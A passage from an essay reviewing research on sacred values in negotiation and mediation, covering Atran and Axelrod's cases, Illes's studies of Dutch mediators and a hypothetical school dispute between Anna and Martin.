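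In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) accept this limit. They write that showing respect for another group's core values is easy, or even possible, only when it doesn't compromise one's own. They also report interviews with Israeli and Palestinian leaders, who responded much as their publics had but wanted more. Musa Abu Marzouk of Hamas said that an apology was important "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then in opposition, said that Palestinians who recognised a Jewish state would also have to change their textbooks and accept border adjustments to protect Israel's main airport.

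In Atran and Axelrod's historical cases, the symbolic gesture also came before the material settlement. In 1951 Israel badly needed money, but it would not discuss compensation from West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the immeasurable suffering of the Jews but insisted that most Germans had abhorred the crimes. Atran and Axelrod consider this half-hearted, but it was enough for talks to begin. Many in the Arab and Muslim world rejected Donald Rumsfeld's apology for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib as insincere, because he blamed a few soldiers and called their conduct un-American. Adenauer had hedged too, so it would have been hard to predict from the wording alone which apology would work.

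Atran and Axelrod also argue that negotiators should not leave sacred values until last, because doing so blocks agreement even on mundane matters. This seems to conflict with the success of the pairs who set values aside in 1988. The surveys cannot resolve the conflict because they varied what the other side offered, not when anyone raised values, so the advice on timing rests on cases that Atran and Axelrod selected. The advice is plausible for people who regard the mundane matters as part of the sacred one, as settlers may regard each hill in the West Bank. People who have only strong preferences, rather than sacred values, may be able to start with the mundane matters.

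Atran and Axelrod also suggest making use of the ambiguity in sacred values. The United States had promised to accept only Japan's unconditional surrender, then reinterpreted its own promise so that the emperor could keep his title and liberty. They suggest that Palestinians might come to think of Jerusalem as its Arab suburbs and part of the Temple Mount. A mediator could not make that decision for them.

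People may also call a value sacred and still compromise on it. Illes describes research by Tenbrunsel and colleagues (2009), who found that negotiators stood by their sacred values when they had a good alternative to a deal but traded them when their alternative was poor. The researchers called such values "pseudo-sacred". The label is a little harsh, since a person with no good alternative may give up something she holds sacred and regret it for the rest of her life. Still, the finding shows that a mediator can't tell how someone will act just by asking whether a value is negotiable.

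### What mediators do

Professional mediators regularly deal with disputes about values and seem to find them hard to settle. Illes cites an analysis by Bercovitch and Houston (1996) in which mediation succeeded in 70% of conflicts over resources and 50.4% of conflicts over ideology. The two kinds of conflict no doubt differ in other ways too, such as how long they last before a mediator arrives.

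Illes and two colleagues interviewed 19 Dutch mediators about disputes between divorced parents, neighbours, colleagues and others. The mediators named 66 techniques that they used or thought might work and 15 that they thought might do harm, with nine on both lists. One mediator said that ordinary bargaining would fail because people would refuse to give up part of a value. Another avoided a style of mediation that explores people's deepest convictions, expecting the parties to hold to their norms more firmly and lose sight of the issue. Illes concludes that mediators should address differences in values without dwelling on them.

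In one quarrel, a Dutch family complained about late-night noise from their Russian neighbours, who often had relatives to stay. When they talked, it turned out that the Dutch family didn't much mind the noise but found the lack of warning discourteous. For the Russians, an open house was part of family life. The Russians agreed to announce visits in advance, and the Dutch agreed to say when something bothered them. Neither family had to give up its idea of a good neighbour.

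Twelve of the 19 cases ended with new rules of behaviour of this kind, although one of these outcomes was the mediator's forecast for a case still in progress. Six ended in compromise and one in failure. The mediators chose which cases to describe, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the approach succeeds. But they do suggest that opponents can discuss values and then settle on something much more specific.

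In another case, a man complained about noise from the married couple next door. As the neighbours talked, the mediator realised that the man was reporting domestic violence. The wife wanted him to stay out of it, and her husband did not want mediation. A mediator who discussed only the noise might have produced an agreement about quiet hours and missed the violence. But neighbours should not be negotiating a norm about whether a man may hit his wife.

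Some of the Dutch mediators also warned stubborn clients what would happen if they ended up in court. Research on sacred values suggests that a warning about money could make people more stubborn. Illes tested this with students. In the first experiment, 101 of them gave their opinion on Black Pete, a character in a Dutch children's festival traditionally played in blackface, and imagined a mediation with someone who disagreed. Neither a warning about costs nor one about losing control of the outcome significantly affected how they said they would behave. But 93 of the 101 wanted to keep the character, and some of those 93 were quite open to changing his appearance or even dropping him, so the subject was probably not sacred to many of them.

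In the second experiment, 104 people recalled a conflict over values from their own lives. Those who imagined a mediator warning them about losing control were more motivated to continue than those who received no warning (5.48 versus 4.49 on a seven-point scale). Those warned about costs were less inclined to avoid the conflict. However, Illes collected the no-warning group's answers after those of the other two groups, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. Neither experiment provides much evidence that mentioning costs backfires when people care about a value but are willing to trade it off.

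### Exploring values and bargaining over them

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in what people were doing when values came up. In the 1988 exercises, they tried to understand each other's values before bargaining, and nobody asked them to concede anything. This can make an opponent seem less alien. In the framing experiments, they had to make concessions while believing that each one affected a value, which can make giving way feel like a betrayal.

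If a mediator asks Martin why trust matters to him and lets Anna hear the answer, he loses nothing by explaining. If the mediator then asks how much trust he would give up for quieter lessons, he may well refuse to answer. She could get further by asking what time the cupboard should open. The school could also say in its letter to parents that the rule is not a judgement on any pupil's honesty. This would be easy to do and would answer part of his complaint. Offering to cut his school trip fees if he drops his objection would probably offend him.

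This works only if the letter's writer knows what Martin's complaint is. A letter thanking parents for their commitment to "balance" would acknowledge something he never said, and he might find it as hollow as Rumsfeld's critics found that apology. An inaccurate restatement can therefore harm a negotiation, whether or not it also wrongs the person.

Most of the experiments used students or online volunteers who had no history with their opponent and did not have to live with the result. The travel managers in the study by Schuster and colleagues received their values from a company code a few minutes before defending them. These assigned values still made people less satisfied, so values that someone has held for thirty years might well have a larger effect. But real opponents can also take breaks, consult friends and meet again next week. The experiments are therefore better evidence that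 bargaining over values can cause trouble than of how much trouble it would cause at a school.

Ginges and colleagues surveyed people whose own homes and claims were at stake, so the participants were responding from values they actually held. But each participant responded alone, and to a hypothetical deal. A settler who became less hostile after reading about a Palestinian concession did not have to vote for the deal or defend that vote to neighbours.

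In moral graph elicitation, people also answer alone and don't bargain. This spares them the pressure that makes disputes about values hard to settle, but they never get to know an opponent, which may be what made the values-first exercises work. In the trial, 75.2% of participants said the process had increased their respect for others, but none of them had to reach an agreement with those people. Anna might likewise think better of parents like Martin after reading his card, and still lose patience with him when he turns down her third timetable.
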